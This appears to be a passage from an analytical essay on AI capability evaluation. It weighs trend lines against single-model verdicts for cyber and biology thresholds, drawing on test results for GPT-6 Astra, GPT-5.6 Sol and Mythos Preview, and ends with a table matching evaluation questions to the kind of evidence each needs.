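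Outside tests by Irregular were less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite, and had no success against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's successes still count despite these failures, because the two sets of tests covered different targets under different conditions, and Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. But the failures are relevant to the word "many" in OpenAI's definition. The system card describes successes against one browser and one operating system, without saying how many other hardened targets OpenAI tried. Even if the seven Elite challenges were a random sample of such targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.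 The evidence therefore proves that Astra can break into some well-protected systems, but not how many. It supports OpenAI's decision to treat the model as Critical better than it supports the claim that Astra meets every part of the definition.

### Could a trend have replaced the verdict?

A trend line could not have established that Astra was Critical, because none measured what the definition of Critical requires. UK AISI measures time horizons in hours of human work on self-contained tasks, and nobody has shown how many hours correspond to breaking into a hardened browser. UK AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

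Extrapolating from the previous release would have been misleading as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Anyone who expected another step of that size would have underestimated Astra, which solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 15% for Sol. These scores are comparable because Irregular tested both models on the same version of the suite. In Irregular's earlier report, Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. Comparing Astra's score with that figure would have made the improvement look like a factor of four instead of two and a half.

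Difficulty levels don't show whether a score meets a threshold either. Irregular sorts its challenges by how hard it expects them to be, yet Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones and 17% of the Hard ones. So a trend line that reaches "Hard" on such a scale doesn't show that models have mastered all the easier challenges.

A trend could still have justified preparing safeguards before a verdict, because they take time to build. A company that waits for a positive verdict will either delay the release or go ahead without them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that.

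### Methods that suit only one purpose

OpenAI counts every refused question as one the model could have answered. This makes sense for a verdict on one model, because it gives an upper limit on the model's ability and makes a score below the threshold more reassuring. But it would distort a trend, because a rise in refusals would look like a gain in ability. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some biology tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in those scores to its safety training rather than to new abilities.

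Replacing tests has the opposite effect. OpenAI dropped two of its older cyber tests because the best models had saturated them. That would break a trend line unless testers linked the old tests to the new ones, but a verdict on Astra needs only tests that are hard enough for Astra.

### When a model surprises

A trend lets testers predict how the next model will perform, and they can question the trend if the model departs from that prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, and from there AISI's February doubling time implied about 40 minutes for the best model of April 2026. If success rates fell with task length as in METR's data, a model with that horizon would have had roughly a 32% chance of solving an eight-hour task, and about a one in a thousand chance of solving six such tasks once each. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Even a model with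 four times the expected time horizon would have had only about a 5% chance of solving all six once each.

Mythos Preview was therefore almost certainly well above the February trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics' argument that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, since GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The match doesn't show that the jump was small, because GPT-5.5 was also above the earlier trend. The absence of a catastrophe depends on safeguards and defenders as much as on the model.

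Trends can also expose a bad test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and Astra scored 0% in both its normal and helpful-only versions. Random guessing should score about 20%. When a stronger model scores zero on a test where a weaker one had a low score, testers should suspect the way the stronger model answered, or the test, before they conclude that an ability was lost. OpenAI has retired this test, partly because some earlier checkpoints had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one right answer.

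When a model is found to be below a capability level, its improvement over the previous model suggests how soon to test again. OpenAI found that Astra was below the Critical level in biology, using several new tests with provisional thresholds. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and two more steps of that size would reach the threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting which animal cells certain bat viruses can enter, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.45, and it would take 15 more such steps to reach the threshold of 0.75. Two models are far too few for a forecast, and the steps can be uneven, as Astra's leap in cybersecurity shows, but OpenAI can use the comparison to decide which of the two tests to watch more closely.

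### Which evidence for which question?

The better evidence depends on whether a question concerns a rate, a single model or a type of target that nobody has tested yet.

| Question | Better evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Are the best models improving? | Trend | One odd result can hardly reverse the direction |
| How long do defenders have to prepare? | Trend, with a wide margin | A verdict on one model gives no rate |
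| How far do open models lag behind closed ones? | Trend | The answer depends on several release dates |
| Can this model complete this attack now? | Verdict | One valid success is enough |
| Can developers release this model without more safeguards? | Verdicts from several kinds of test | A single failure may come from luck, refusal or weak elicitation |
| Did an update make the model better at an attack? | Many attempts with both checkpoints | Three and six completions out of ten are within chance |
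| Can AI break into defended networks? | Verdict from a defended range | A trend on undefended targets doesn't cover them |
| Does a surprising model mean faster progress? | Both | The verdict shows the jump, and later models on the same tasks show whether it lasts |
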